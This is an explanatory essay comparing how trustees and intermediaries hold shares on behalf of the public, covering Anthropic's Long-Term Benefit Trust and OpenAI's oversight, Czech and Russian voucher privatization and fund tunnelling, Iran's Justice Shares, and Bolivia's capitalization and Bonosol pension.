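In 2023 Anthropic left shareholders a way to bypass the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that shareholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust on terms the company hadn't published, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the trustees could do anything shareholders disliked.

The override isn't in the company's charter. By loops's reading of the version in force in early October 2026, converting the Class T share into an ordinary one requires the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shares. He concludes that the power to dismantle the trust must be in the trust agreement, and presumes that using it requires some large majority of shareholders. That agreement was secret, as was a voting agreement that might bind the trustees in their choice of directors.

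The prospectus at least shows whose votes count. According to Zvi's reading, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. For votes on such special matters, employees other than the founders received a new class of shares, Class E. These shares carry no income and disappear when the Class F shares do. Anthropic distributes them almost entirely in proportion to the shares that employees have pledged to charity.

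Giving the most votes to the people who have pledged to give away the most money is a clever idea, because they gain least from putting profit first. But they are still employees, and their boss is one of the founders. If the trustees tried to force out Dario Amodei over safety, the people entitled to overrule them would be Amodei, his sister, their five co-founders and the staff who work for them. Outside shareholders could not overrule the trustees against the founders' will, which protects the trust well from Wall Street, but it has little protection from the management it supervises.

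OpenAI's staff defeated their board in 2023 by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff have a legal way to reach the same result. One argument for this is that a trust can also go wrong, so some group has to be able to stop five trustees who answer to nobody. Employees who understand the technology may be better suited to that role than investors, but it is strange to give it to them if the trust exists in case the company's own people are mistaken.

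Zvi expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, though probably long after the company expects AI to transform the world. Until then, the trustees keep their board majority only as long as the founders and employees tolerate how they use it.

### Who disciplines a trustee

Beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue the trustee, as workers often can when a trust holds their employer's shares. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a "purpose trust", which serves an aim instead of named people, so it has no beneficiaries who can demand an account from the trustees. The law or the trust's own documents must give someone else the power to enforce it. The OpenAI Foundation's beneficiaries are the public, but only the attorneys general can act on their behalf.

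Trustees in this position depend mainly on one another. A conscientious group can stay that way for a long time because its members tend to choose conscientious successors. But if a majority grows too close to the company, the minority can only resign, and the public may never learn why because the trust does not have to make any public filings.

They also depend on the company for information. Anthropic must notify the trust before certain steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. An earlier charter gave the trust five calendar days' notice before a sale of shares with half or more of the votes, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. That leaves part-time trustees little time to find a lawyer and get advice. At OpenAI, the company's own compliance chief, with outside lawyers, trains the directors who sit on both boards in their duty to put the mission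 first.

The attorneys general are the only outside check with legal force. They had the most leverage in 2025, when OpenAI needed them not to object, but most of its future decisions won't depend on that. The attorneys general can still sue to enforce the commitments, but they must first find out about a breach, mostly from meetings with the people responsible for it. Future attorneys general may also have other priorities.

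Anthropic has no equivalent. Delaware law lets shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation sue its directors for failing to balance profit with the public good, but only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offering price, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. Citizens who want to defend humanity's interest in Anthropic this way would therefore need to own enough stock, alone or with other shareholders, and their suit would be against the directors, not the trustees.

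There is no public evidence that either body has used its position for private gain. The more likely failure is that a body never uses its power when it should, which is hard to distinguish from having no reason to use it. To make this easier to judge, OpenAI could fill most of the Foundation's board with people who don't sit on the company's board. Anthropic could publish the trust agreement in full, give the trustees their own technical staff, and let an outside body choose two of the five trustees. The outside body might choose badly, but the trustees it chose would not owe their seats to the others and could say in public what they had seen.

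## Voucher funds in Czechoslovakia and Russia

The bodies that oversee OpenAI and Anthropic act for billions of people who own nothing in either company. In the early 1990s, by contrast, Czechoslovakia and Russia gave millions of citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in former state companies, because hardly anyone had the savings to buy the companies. State enterprises had produced 97% of Czechoslovakia's output under communism, so almost the whole economy needed new owners. Most people there passed their vouchers to private investment funds, and some fund managers stole from the funds. In Russia, most of the shares went to the companies' workers and managers, and the managers ended up with control.

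### How people bid for companies

A Czechoslovak citizen could buy a booklet of 1,000 points for about $34 (Fitzsimmons 2002, *Investment Privatization Funds, Banks and Corporate Governance in the Czech Republic*). Holders could not exchange the points for cash. They could only bid for shares with them or give them to a fund that would bid. More than 80% of Czech adults took part.

The sale took place in two waves, each with several rounds. Weiss and Nikitin (1998) explain the rules in *Performance of Czech Companies by Ownership Structure*. At the start of each round, the government announced a price for each company's shares, and people sent in their orders. If orders did not exceed the number of shares on offer, everyone got what they had asked for. If orders exceeded supply by no more than 25%, every bidder's order was cut by the same proportion. If the excess was larger, nobody got any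 shares and the government raised the price for the next round. The first wave ran from February to December 1992 and took five rounds.

The rules treated everybody alike, but few people could tell whether a cement works was worth 50 points a share or 500. Most of the companies were also tiny for listed companies. Weiss and Nikitin think the median listed Czech company was probably worth less than $1 million. The country had about 30 listed companies for every billion dollars of national output, compared with one in the United States. Few analysts follow companies that small, and an owner who wants to sell may not find a buyer.

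### Who collected the vouchers

By the end of 1991, fewer than a million people had registered, and polls found that most people didn't trust the scheme. *Market with Vouchers and Investment Funds* describes a sudden change in mid-January 1992, when the Harvard Fund, and then its rivals, guaranteed to buy back their shares at a fixed minimum price. The fund belonged to Viktor Kožený, a returned emigrant in his twenties who had named his firm after the university he attended. He advertised a tenfold return on the price of the voucher booklet.

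Kožený's promise to pay ten times the price of a voucher booklet was less reckless than it sounds, because the shares a booklet could buy were worth even more on paper. *Institutional Investors in the Czech Voucher Privatisation* (Šuterová, 2020) gives the book value of the companies in the first wave as nearly 300 billion crowns. Divided among some eight million participants, that came to more than 35,000 crowns each, about three times the roughly 10,000 crowns Kožený was offering for a booklet that cost about 1,000.

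Šuterová's figures show how much the funds collected. The first wave includes Slovakia, which became a separate country in January 1993.

| | First wave (1992) | Second wave (from April 1994) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies offered | 1,491 | 861 |
| Funds taking part | 429 | 349 |
| Funds' share of all vouchers | 72% | 63.5% |
| Ten largest managers' share of the funds' vouchers | 67% | 51.2% |
| Ten largest managers' share of all vouchers | 48% | 33% |

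Fitzsimmons reports that the five largest funds of the first wave managed 38% of the points. Kožený's was the second largest, and the other four belonged to three banks and an insurance company. Banks had the advantage of branches, staff who could read a balance sheet, and customers who already trusted them with their savings. The state still owned large stakes in the big banks, so when it sold a company to the public, the largest shareholder could be a fund run by a bank that the state partly owned. *State Ownership and Control in the Czech Republic* (2009) compares the state's potential control over privatized companies to a corporate pyramid, though the state did not fully use that control.

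The same banks lent to the companies whose shares their funds voted. Weiss and Nikitin point out that a bank could earn more by staying on good terms with a company's managers, and keeping them as customers, than by having its fund replace them. Managers could therefore protect their jobs by giving their company's business to a bank whose fund held its shares.

After the bidding ended, the funds traded shares among themselves and with other investors. The law limited the combined stake of all funds under one manager to 20% of any company, so the funds sold their smallest stakes and built up others to the limit. Kocenda and Valachy (2002) describe frequent and rapid changes of ownership during 1995 and into 1996, a period Czechs called the third wave. By then some 15 funds owned two thirds of all the shares on the Prague stock exchange, according to IR Impact's *Governance Czech-Up* (1996).

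### Neither mutual funds nor holding companies

Reformers wanted the funds to be demanding owners that would dismiss bad managers and reorganize companies. Ellerman, then an economist at the World Bank, argues in *Voucher Privatization with Investment Funds* that they were badly designed for this job. He compares them with two kinds of investor in richer countries. A mutual fund owns a small part of many listed companies and sells its shares in any that perform poorly. A holding company owns all or nearly all of each of its companies, so it keeps most of the gain from reorganizing one.

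The voucher funds had the duties of a holding company but the limits of a mutual fund. They couldn't easily sell most of their shares, which had no real market. They also had little reason to improve a company, since a fund with a 20% stake would get only a fifth of the benefit. A typical fund had to look after scores of companies, and its managers knew finance or law but not industry. It had no capital to invest, because people had given it vouchers instead of money. The worst companies needed bankruptcy proceedings, in which creditors take over from shareholders, so a fund's votes would have had little effect.

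Ellerman then asks who supervises the funds. Reformers had introduced them because scattered shareholders can't supervise a company's managers. But the funds' own shares were also scattered across the population, so people who each had too little at stake to watch a company now had to watch a fund. The people who ran a fund usually worked for a separate management company, which had a contract with the fund and didn't have to own any of it. Weiss and Nikitin add that most of these contracts were long-term, and that anyone who collected proxies from other shareholders to vote against a manager had to get them notarized.

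Investors couldn't punish a manager by leaving, because almost all the funds were closed-end. In an open-end fund, investors can return their shares to the fund and receive their part of the assets in cash, so a bad manager soon has less money to manage. In a closed-end fund, they can only sell to another investor, so the manager keeps the same assets and fee even if the share price collapses.

Managers who had run funds in the first wave had one reason to behave well, because a good record in 1993 would help them attract vouchers for new funds in the second. That incentive ended with the second wave. There were no more vouchers to attract, and nobody would buy new fund shares at full price when existing ones sold for much less than the assets behind them.

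### What honest work paid

In Ellerman's example, a fund owns 30% of a company and pays its manager 3% of the fund's assets each year. If the manager makes the company worth $100 more, the fund gains $30 and the manager's annual fee rises by 3% of that, or $0.90. A Western holding company might keep $90 or more of a $100 gain.

Now suppose the manager owns another firm and gets the company to overpay it by $100. The fund's stake loses $30 in value and the manager's fee falls by $0.90, so the manager comes out about $99 ahead. To earn as much honestly, the manager would have to raise the company's value by about $11,000. Even a high chance of getting caught might not deter the manager, because if the only penalty is returning the money, stealing pays better than honest work unless the manager expects to be caught more than 99% of the time.

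The example slightly understates the value of honest work to the manager, who receives the extra fee every year for as long as the company keeps its higher value. If the manager discounts future income at 10% a year, $0.90 a year forever is worth $9 today. The theft also reduces the fee every year, so it is worth about $91, which is still ten times as much. Czech managers had less incentive to work honestly than Ellerman's numbers imply, since the law capped the stake at 20% and the fee at 2%, which gives $0.40 instead of $0.90. Managers could have chosen a share of the fund's profits instead, but Weiss and Nikitin report that almost all of them took the fixed fee.

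Fitzsimmons cites more hopeful research on Russia. Former state companies were so badly run that small improvements could bring enormous gains, so a fund might find it worth acting even if most of the benefit went to others. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of the 20% stake, but the gains would help the fund's investors much more than its manager, who makes the decisions.

Better pay would have narrowed the gap but not closed it. Polish fund managers were to receive 15% of their fund's assets after ten years, in addition to their fees. If a fund owned 30% of a company, a $100 rise in the company's value would earn the manager another $4.50, provided the manager was willing to wait.

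Ellerman suspects that the rules favored fund managers because many of the officials who ran privatization hoped to work in finance after leaving government. They could see that the quickest fortunes were there, and they had little interest in making life harder for their future colleagues. This may explain why a fee based on a fund's size seemed acceptable to them.

### How managers emptied the funds

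The word "tunnelling" comes from the Czech Republic, where it suggested carrying off a company's assets through an underground passage. Weiss and Nikitin list methods, taken from a 1997 paper by a Czech Finance Ministry author, that mostly looked like ordinary business. For example, a manager signed a contract requiring the fund to deliver certain shares by a certain date or pay a large penalty. The manager then deliberately missed the date, which looked like carelessness to an outsider, and the penalty the fund paid eventually reached the manager.

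Another method was to sell shares the fund held to a buyer who promised to pay over as long as 30 years. The buyer immediately resold the shares, distributed the money and declared bankruptcy, leaving the fund with a worthless claim. Managers also drove up the price of rarely traded shares and then sold them to the fund, which in some cases had previously owned them. One bank-run fund sold everything it had and put the cash into a no-interest account at that bank.

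The Trend fund shows why other investors didn't intervene. Its largest problem should have been easy to fix, because a major shareholder, the Czech Value Trust, had enough votes to dismiss the managers and enough money at stake to make it worthwhile. The trust did dismiss them, but by the time the new managers took control, almost nothing was left in the fund. Weiss and Nikitin, writing in 1998, knew of no later hostile attempt to remove a fund's managers.

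An investor who buys shares in a fund at half the value of its assets ought to be able to remove the managers, sell the assets and double their money. This threat normally protects small shareholders who do nothing themselves, but in the Czech Republic managers saw it coming and had time to respond.

Some fund managers used their votes to turn a fund into an industrial holding company, which freed them from the limits on funds. Kožený's Harvard funds also became a holding company, and a Prague court later convicted him in his absence of defrauding the funds' shareholders.

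The courts were slow and had little experience of securities law, and managers could often take the money without breaking the law. *Tunneling* (Johnson et al., 2000) finds that courts in countries with civil law, the continental European tradition, accept some transactions that courts in common-law countries such as Britain would be less likely to allow. Its cases come from France, Belgium and Italy, so better-trained Czech judges might not have stopped all such transactions.

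### Did fund ownership help the companies?

Some of the best-known early results favored the funds. In *Ownership and corporate governance*, Claessens, Djankov and Pohl (1997) studied 706 Czech companies from 1992 to 1995. Companies whose shares were in fewer hands were more profitable and had higher market values, and large stakes held by bank-run funds seemed especially useful. The researchers also checked for harm when a company's main bank ran a fund with a large stake in it, but found a benefit. In *Ownership Concentration and Corporate Performance in the Czech Republic*, Claessens and Djankov extended the period to 1997 and again found that companies with more concentrated ownership were more profitable. These companies also had higher output per worker.

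Fitzsimmons, reviewing the debate, also concludes that the banks were a good influence. They could lend to companies that had few other sources of money, and the banks had few better places to invest.

Weiss and Nikitin object that most of this research compares companies' levels of performance, when it should compare changes in performance. The funds knew more than the public when they bid for shares, so they probably picked better companies to begin with, and the strong performance of those companies doesn't show that the funds improved them. The funds also bid against one another, which pushed up the prices of the shares they wanted. When Weiss and Nikitin looked at changes in performance, they found that concentrated ownership helped only if the large owner was not a fund. Their evidence is thin, however, because one of their main data sets has only 125 observations, and a fund was the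 largest owner in 38 of them.

They add that funds often traded at less than half the value of their assets, which suggests that investors thought the managers were destroying more than half the value. The discount isn't necessarily a sign of theft, because a legal fee that sounds modest can cost investors as much as a large theft. If a fund pays its manager 2% of its assets every year and its shareholders another 2%, and never liquidates, the manager will receive half of everything it pays out. A buyer who understands this will pay only half of what the assets are worth.

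*Ownership and Firm Performance After Large-Scale Privatization* has much better coverage, including nearly every medium and large company that the Czechs privatized. Companies improved when a foreign owner had a large stake. Those with private Czech owners did no better than those the state had kept. The Czech owners cut labor costs and sales without raising profits. This result combines funds with other private domestic owners, so it doesn't show that funds in particular did badly. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that funds turned companies around.

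Reported profits may also have been low partly because managers diverted money from otherwise sound companies. *Ownership structure and the temptation to loot*, by Cull, Matesova and Shirley, presents evidence that Czech owners stripped companies of assets and also looted them, borrowing heavily with no intention of repaying and spending the money on themselves. Lenders bore the loss on such loans, and because the state still owned part of the large Czech lenders, citizens could lose as taxpayers as well as shareholders.

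Šuterová offers the strongest defense of the funds on this point. She used daily prices from 1993 to 1999 to compare the returns of 149 funds with those of the Prague stock market. An honest fund that holds a mixture of Czech shares should rise and fall with the market, and most of these funds did. She concludes that tunnelling was an exception and that it would be wrong to say the funds in general failed.

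Her test would miss a good deal of theft. If investors expect a manager to steal, the fund's price will be low from the start and can then move with the market. Tunnelling from the companies themselves lowers both the fund's price and the market index, so comparing the two won't reveal it. She also had no prices for funds that never traded publicly. Even so, 27 of her 149 funds (18%) had been involved in fraud. That fits her claim that most managers didn't steal, but it is still a lot for people who had put most of their wealth into a single fund.

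### The reforms of 1998

The reform with the best evidence behind it made it easier for investors to withdraw their money. In April 1998 the lower house of the Czech parliament passed a bill that required closed-end funds to become open-end if their shares traded too far below the value of their assets. If a fund has assets worth 100 crowns a share but its shares sell for 50, opening the fund lets an investor redeem a share for 100 crowns. The manager must sell assets to pay the investor, and no longer earns fees on them. A manager who has already emptied the fund cannot pay, which reveals that the assets are gone.

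Weiss and Nikitin noticed that the gap between fund prices and asset values had begun to shrink before the bill became law, because investors expected it to pass. Šuterová later found that in 1998 most funds' prices became less volatile and investors valued the funds more highly. The C.S. Funds, the most notorious case of fraud, instead became cheaper and more volatile, as one would expect if they had few assets left.

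These results don't isolate the effect of opening the funds, because the Czech Republic also set up its first securities commission in 1998, and Šuterová's method detects when prices changed but not which law changed them. Opening a fund works only if someone values its assets honestly, since an investor who cashes out at an inflated value takes money from those who stay. The reform came six years after the first wave, so although it protected what was still in the funds, it did not bring back what managers had already taken.

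The government had hoped that owning shares would make people support a market economy, but in surveys, large majorities of Czechs said that voucher privatization was a way to enrich a few people at everyone else's expense.

### Russian workers got shares and managers got the votes

Russia began giving every citizen a voucher in October 1992. People could sell their vouchers, and many who needed cash did. A Russian who sold a voucher to a fund had no further claim, whereas a Czech who gave points to a fund at least became one of its shareholders.

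A company's workers and managers also had first choice of its shares. Under the most popular of three plans, they could together buy 51% of the voting shares on favorable terms before the public auction. They held about two thirds of the average privatized company's shares in 1994, and still more than half in 1996.

On paper this was broad ownership without an intermediary, but the managers soon became one. They kept the list of shareholders, collected voting proxies from their staff, and warned workers that they might lose their jobs if they sold shares to outsiders. A director who owned 5% of a company and controlled the votes on the workers' 46% had a majority. If that director moved $100 from the company to a private firm, the director lost only $5 on their own shares. It was hard for workers to organize against directors who could fire them.

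Managers also bought the shares. Many companies paid wages late or not at all, and Ellerman points out that unpaid workers would sell their shares cheaply to a manager who could borrow from one of the new banks. He thinks this kept managers from improving their companies, because buying a larger part of the company was easier than making it worth more. He would have preferred insiders' shares to be locked in place, for instance in a trust for employees.

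The funds were too weak to stop any of this. According to Galbithink's *Voucher Privatization Funds in the Russian Federation*, about 500 funds in Russia collected 23.2% of all vouchers but owned only roughly 6% of the privatized companies. Their stakes were small because most of the shares had gone to insiders or stayed with the state. *Investment Funds in Mass Privatization* (1997), a World Bank publication, judged that funds in both Russia and the Czech Republic had either failed to increase the value of their holdings or failed to share the gains, and that they paid extremely low dividends. By 1996 many had gone out of business. Pistor and Spicer (1996), in *Investment Funds In Mass Privatization And Beyond*, found that the survivors had become holding companies or joined larger financial groups.

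### Loans for shares

The Russian state kept large stakes in some of the country's most valuable companies, including oil and metal producers. In 1995 the government was short of money and faced an election the next year. Under a scheme called loans-for-shares, it borrowed from a few well-connected banks and gave them shares in these companies as security. The banks could vote the shares while the loans were outstanding. When the government didn't repay, the banks could sell the shares, and they generally sold them to firms they controlled.

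Auctions were supposed to decide which bank could make each loan, but some banks organized auctions that they or their allies then won. Onexim Bank organized the auction for 38% of the mining company Norilsk Nickel and won it with a bid of $170.1 million, barely above the $170 million minimum. The auction commission had disqualified a rival's bid of $355 million. The intermediary in this case was the state, which had held the shares for the public and let its allies take them.

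Treisman (2010), in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*, agrees that the scheme looked corrupt but thinks its fame has misled people. The stakes were a small part of the market, most of the prices were in line with international practice, and the scheme explains little of the growth in inequality. In his view, Soviet-era industrial managers gained more than the bankers. If he is right, most of the loss occurred at thousands of factories where workers had owned the shares, and these got far less attention.

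Control of Russian industry was highly concentrated by the summer of 2003. In the sample used in *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (Guriev and Rachinsky, 2006), the companies of three businessmen alone, Oleg Deripaska, Roman Abramovich and Vladimir Kadannikov, employed about 505,000 people, or 11.7% of the workers. Abramovich had obtained much of the oil company Sibneft through loans-for-shares, while Kadannikov had run the carmaker AvtoVAZ since before the Soviet Union fell.

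### Was there a better way?

Defenders of voucher privatization say it had to be fast because support for reform was fragile and officials of the old regime might have regained control of companies that stayed with the state. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny argue in *Voucher Privatization* (1994) that politics largely dictated the decision to use vouchers and even the details of the design. Russia did move quickly. By September 1993, less than a year after it issued the first vouchers, privatized firms employed more than a fifth of its industrial workers.

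It is unclear whether delaying privatization would have done much damage. *State Ownership and Control in the Czech Republic* finds that companies under state control performed increasingly badly, which supports privatizing quickly. But *Ownership and Firm Performance After Large-Scale Privatization* finds that private Czech owners did no better than the state. If so, privatizing quickly achieved little in the short run except where a foreign investor took over.

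The funds' defenders also say that the alternatives were no better. Fitzsimmons argues that doubts about the banks' expertise and incentives applied to virtually every other possible owner too, and that a flawed system is almost certainly better than one that doesn't work at all. Without funds, a Czech company might have had thousands of owners with a few shares each, and its managers would have been accountable to nobody. Russia's experience supports this. Workers there held shares directly, could see what was happening in their factory, and met one another every day, but still lost control to the managers.

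This is a good argument for having funds, but it doesn't justify the rules the Czechs gave them. Five months passed between the last round of bidding in December 1992 and the first issue of shares in May 1993, and the second wave didn't begin until April 1994. Without delaying any round of bidding, Parliament could have used that time to set a date by which every fund had to let its investors cash out, or to ban deals between a fund and its manager's own firms.

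Stricter rules from the start might have made the Czech funds safer, but they would have kept some founders from starting funds, and far fewer people might have become shareholders. Fewer than a million people had registered before the funds began to advertise, and Kožený's campaign did more to raise that number than the government's appeals.

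## Citizens' shares in Iran and Bolivia

Czechs could at least choose which fund got their vouchers. Iran and Bolivia assigned shares in state companies to millions of citizens but decided who would hold the shares. Iranians remained owners on paper for years and received little money. Elderly Bolivians received a yearly payment, which continued after the government took the energy shares that had helped to pay for it.

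### Who got Justice Shares

Iran's cabinet approved the Justice Shares scheme in November 2005, a few months after Mahmoud Ahmadinejad became president. The first round reached 5.5 million people. After the second round, the government claimed a total of 41 million, according to the sociologist Kevan Harris in MR Online's *Pseudo-Privatization in the Islamic Republic*. By 2019 more than 47 million Iranians owned Justice Shares, according to Al-Monitor's *How Iran's 'justice shares' impede state divestment from the economy* (2019).

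The shares were meant for the poorest 60% of the population, with villagers and nomads among those given priority. *انحراف 43 درصدی سهام عدالت از جامعه هدف*, an analysis by Abdollahi (2020) for the newspaper Farhikhtegan, found that more than 20 million people who should have received shares had none, while 17 million who did not qualify had some. One likely reason is that the state enrolled whole groups it already had on its lists, including retired government employees, many of whom are not poor.

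The Iranian Privatization Organization's *Executive Bylaw of the Justice Shares Distribution* (2009) set aside up to 40% of the value of the state companies for sale. The original list of 60 companies had shrunk to 49 by 2019. Tehran Bureau's *How companies "privatized" under Ahmadinejad's scheme only serve state-backed owners* reports that some of the more lucrative oil companies left the scheme and less profitable ones replaced them. People would have called this tunnelling if a Czech fund manager had done it.

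### Shares bought on credit

Under the 2009 rules the state sold the shares on credit, though news reports usually describe them as free. The poorest fifth of the population got a 50% discount and could pay over ten years. The next two fifths paid full price over at most ten years. The payments came out of the companies' dividends, and the state kept the shares as security until they were paid for.

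Suppose a family's shares cost $100 and pay dividends of $4 a year. A family in the poorest fifth owes $50 over ten years, or $5 a year, so the whole dividend goes to the state and $1 a year remains unpaid. A slightly richer family owes $10 a year and falls $6 behind each year. After ten years, the first family still owes $10 and the second owes $60. The rules required families to pay the remainder themselves. If they didn't, the state could sell enough of their shares to cover it.

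A later law banned the companies from paying any dividend to the holders until the state had received its overdue installments. Even so, the government made some early payments, reportedly $80 a person in 2007/8 and $40 in 2008/9. The newspaper Etemad called Justice Shares "shares without profit", which Harris explains as the view that the money did not come from company profits. If so, the early payments were effectively welfare.

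According to a note in Harris's article *The Rise of the Subcontractor State* (2013), the officials in charge said that holders had received so little since 2006 because the aim was to make the companies profitable in the long run. A growing company can have good reasons to keep its profits, and the scheme's stated purpose was social justice and wider ownership, not a quick payout. But an owner who gets no dividends can normally expect the share price to rise and can sell, while Iranians had to wait more than ten years to sell.

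### Three steps from a citizen to a vote

The lawyer Zeinab Fallah Tafti describes how the shares were voted in *حقوق غیرمالی و مالی دارندگان سهام عدالت و راهکارهاي تضمین آن* (2012). Citizens belonged to a cooperative in their city, where each member had one vote. The cooperatives in each province owned its investment company and elected the company's board. The 30 provincial companies owned the shares and voted them.

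The first stage had 337 city cooperatives. If 42 million people had been members, the average cooperative would have had about 125,000 of them. Each member could cast proxy votes for at most two others, and Fallah Tafti observes that it would be hard to find a suitable place to meet.

The provincial companies were also weak. A province with one million of the 42 million holders got 1/42 of the scheme's stake in every company, which is less than 1% of a company in which the scheme held 40%. The rules let the provinces form an association to vote together, which would have created the largest block of votes at many companies, but a government that wanted those votes would then have had to capture only one body.

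The state had already tried to keep control by other means. At first the structure had another layer at the top, a broker company in which state bodies held a special class of shares. If the broker raised new capital, all rights to it went to the Privatization Organization instead of the ordinary shareholders. Parliament abolished the broker, and the rules of February 2009 banned government agencies from voting on behalf of the provincial companies or choosing their boards.

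That November, nine months after the ban, the cabinet ordered a government official to represent the citizens' 40% wherever the cooperatives were not yet active. Fallah Tafti thinks the cabinet may have been worried about a lack of expert managers. This is plausible, but the order would also have let ministries keep running the companies they had supposedly given up. A parliamentary commission found that the order had no legal basis, and it was void soon afterwards. The ban worked only because parliament was willing to enforce it against the cabinet.

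### Semi-state owners

While the provinces held the citizens' shares, other blocks went to what Iranians call the semi-state sector. This sector consists of pension funds, religious foundations, banks and military-linked companies that are legally outside the government but closely tied to it. Harris cites a report by parliament's research center on 264 state firms worth $54 billion that changed hands between 2004 and 2009. Justice Shares accounted for 68.5% of the value, blocks sold on the stock exchange for 19%, and transfers to settle government debts for 12.5%.

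By value, citizens were by far the largest new owners. But *The Rise of the Subcontractor State* reports that the provinces together held less than half of the shares at most companies. Thirty small holders with inexperienced boards are no match for one determined buyer with a large block. Between 2007 and 2009, semi-state bodies received shares worth $3.7 billion in 82 firms, and two of these bodies took 46% of those shares. A parliamentary commission reported in 2010 that only 13.5% of some $70 billion in shares had reached the private sector. Harris cites this finding, and Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Starved of Investor Capital to Fuel Extensive Privatizations* (2017) repeats it.

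These figures record who got the shares but not how anyone voted them, so they are indirect evidence about control. Harris also warns against the popular story that the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, simply took over the economy. SHASTA, the investment arm of the national social security organization, was one of the two big buyers, and 27.5 million Iranians lived in households that received money from that organization. A factory worker with a SHASTA pension may have gained more from SHASTA's shares than from her own. Amwaj.media, however, blames semi-state owners for more mismanagement and corruption at power plants, refineries and petrochemical plants.

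### The choice of 2020

In April 2020 Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, ordered the government to let holders trade their shares. *Leader approves vesting of Justice Shares owned by 49mn Iranians* (2020), from the state broadcaster Press TV, adds that they were to get the profits that had built up over the years. Holders could now choose between owning shares in each company directly and owning shares in their provincial investment company. Roughly 19 million chose direct ownership. The other 30 million or so stayed with the provincial companies, many of them by default.

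Holders could sell 30% of their shares at first and 60% later, according to Financial Tribune's *Trade in Justice Shares Revised Upwards*. Trends MENA values the 49 companies in the scheme at $21.8 billion, or about $445 for each of 49 million people. It also reports that the holders' portfolios had grown nearly tenfold. For a poor family, being able to sell part of its shares was probably worth more than 14 years of dividends. Critics told Trends MENA that most of the companies made no profit, which would be a good reason to sell.

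Direct holders also got ordinary voting rights, but these gave each person almost no influence. If the scheme owns 40% of a company, each of the 49 million holders has less than one hundred-millionth of the votes. Direct holding may even have strengthened the semi-state owners. If two fifths of that 40% stake went to direct holders who never voted, only 84% of the votes would be cast, and a shareholder with just over 42% could outvote everyone else.

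People who stayed with the provincial investment companies became direct shareholders in them, rather than holding shares through a cooperative. FEAS's *Central Securities Depository of Iran Posted* reports that five provincial companies held their first general meetings online on December 5, 2020, and 33% of shareholders attended, a high turnout for small investors. This covers only five provinces on one day, but it suggests that some of the apathy came from the difficulty of gathering 125,000 people in one place.

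### How Bolivia split its companies

Bolivia used a different plan for its state companies, called capitalization. Under a 1994 law, a company issued new shares to a foreign investor, who got half of the company and paid the company instead of the treasury. If a company worth $100 million doubled its shares and an investor paid $100 million for the new ones, the company would then be worth $200 million, and the old shares would still be worth $100 million. The Sanders fund would also get half of each company through new shares, but without paying for them.

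The state assigned its existing shares, apart from some that employees bought, to Bolivians who were adults at the end of 1995, but no citizen actually received a share. According to *El BONOSOL*, a Bolivian critique, the shares went first to a trustee in the Bahamas and then to pension managers, and both charged fees. Bolivia's 1996 pension law, *Ley 1732*, reserved the income for funeral costs and a yearly payment to the elderly called the Bonosol. Two private managers ran the collective fund that held the shares, along with workers' new pension accounts.

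The political scientist Carol Graham defended the arrangement in *The Deepening of Market Based Reform* (Brada, Graham and colleagues, 1997). She argued that a custodian would stop poor people from selling their shares and spending the money, and that the payment would give them a reason to support the reform. Others at the workshop worried about governance. Paul Reynolds of the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, expected conflict between the investors and the pension managers and wanted the investors to have clearer control. The economist Josef Brada compared the managers to the Czech funds and doubted that they could both protect people's savings and discipline companies.

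The rules began to change almost immediately. A 1998 law let some citizens hold their own "popular shares", but anyone who failed to register within three years, or four if the government extended the deadline, would forfeit their claim to those who had registered. Congress repealed that clause in November 2000. The Government of Bolivia's *Ley del Bonosol* (2002) then established a lifetime payment from the age of 65 for everyone who had turned 21 by the end of 1995. It was set at 1,800 bolivianos (about $225) a year until the end of 2007.

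The 2002 law also required the managers to put the citizens' shares into the workers' pension funds at their original capitalization value. In exchange, the collective fund would get units in the workers' funds, which it could presumably redeem to pay the Bonosol. If the shares had since lost value, the workers would bear the loss. The same managers worked for both the citizens and the workers, so they could hardly have defended one group against the other. A decree of November 2003 divided the transfer into 24 monthly parts, and another decree stopped it after two.

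### One working day

In a July 2004 referendum on the gas industry, 67% of Bolivian voters agreed that the state should recover ownership of the citizens' shares in the capitalized oil and gas companies. The Hydrocarbons Law of May 2005 also called for the state to recover the shares, and required continued funding for the Bonosol. Evo Morales, who became president in January 2006, therefore had the backing of a popular vote and a statute when he acted.

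The Government of Bolivia's *Decreto Supremo N° 28701* (2006), signed on May 1, transferred the citizens' shares in three companies, Chaco, Andina and Transredes, to the state oil company YPFB free of charge. The state promised to replace the dividends that had been paying for the Bonosol. The decree also ordered YPFB to acquire at least 50% plus one share of each company. The citizens' shares supplied much of that majority, so YPFB needed only the remainder from other owners.

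Government of Bolivia's *Decreto Supremo Nº 28711* (2006) set out the details two weeks later. The managers first had to undo the two monthly transfers of 2003. They then had one working day to put the shares in YPFB's name, and the regulator would take over any manager that refused. YPFB would vote the shares and pass the dividends on to the collective fund. Government of Bolivia's *Ley Nº 1864*, the law of 1998, had protected the fund from creditors and allowed its assets to be disposed of only as the law provided, but this did not prevent the transfer once a newer law allowed it.

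The shares were worth about $700 million, according to Notife's *Bolivia*. Morales told the European Parliament that the funds belonged to the Bolivian state and to the Bolivian people, but these are different owners if the state can sell the shares, borrow against them or use their voting rights to hire its supporters.

In April 2007 the government took the citizens' shares in the telephone company ENTEL as well. The referendum question had covered only oil and gas, so the government needed another argument. Government of Bolivia's *Decreto Supremo Nº 29101* states in its preamble that citizens never had a share in their hands, never sat on the board and never attended a shareholders' meeting, and that the pension managers had acted without any mandate from them. These complaints all seem to have been true. The obvious remedy would have been to give the citizens their shares, or at least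 a say in who voted them. Instead the government gave the shares to a ministry, which also had no mandate from the citizens as shareholders.

### Did the beneficiaries lose anything?

In 2008 the Renta Dignidad replaced the Bonosol, and the old people who had received the Bonosol kept receiving payments. People could claim the new benefit from the age of 60 instead of 65, and those without another pension got 2,400 bolivianos a year instead of 1,800. Younger Bolivians, whom the 1995 cutoff had excluded for life, would now qualify at 60. Much of the money came from a tax on oil and gas. Measured by income, most people were better off than under the old scheme, though the government could have paid for the new benefit from that tax without taking anyone's shares.

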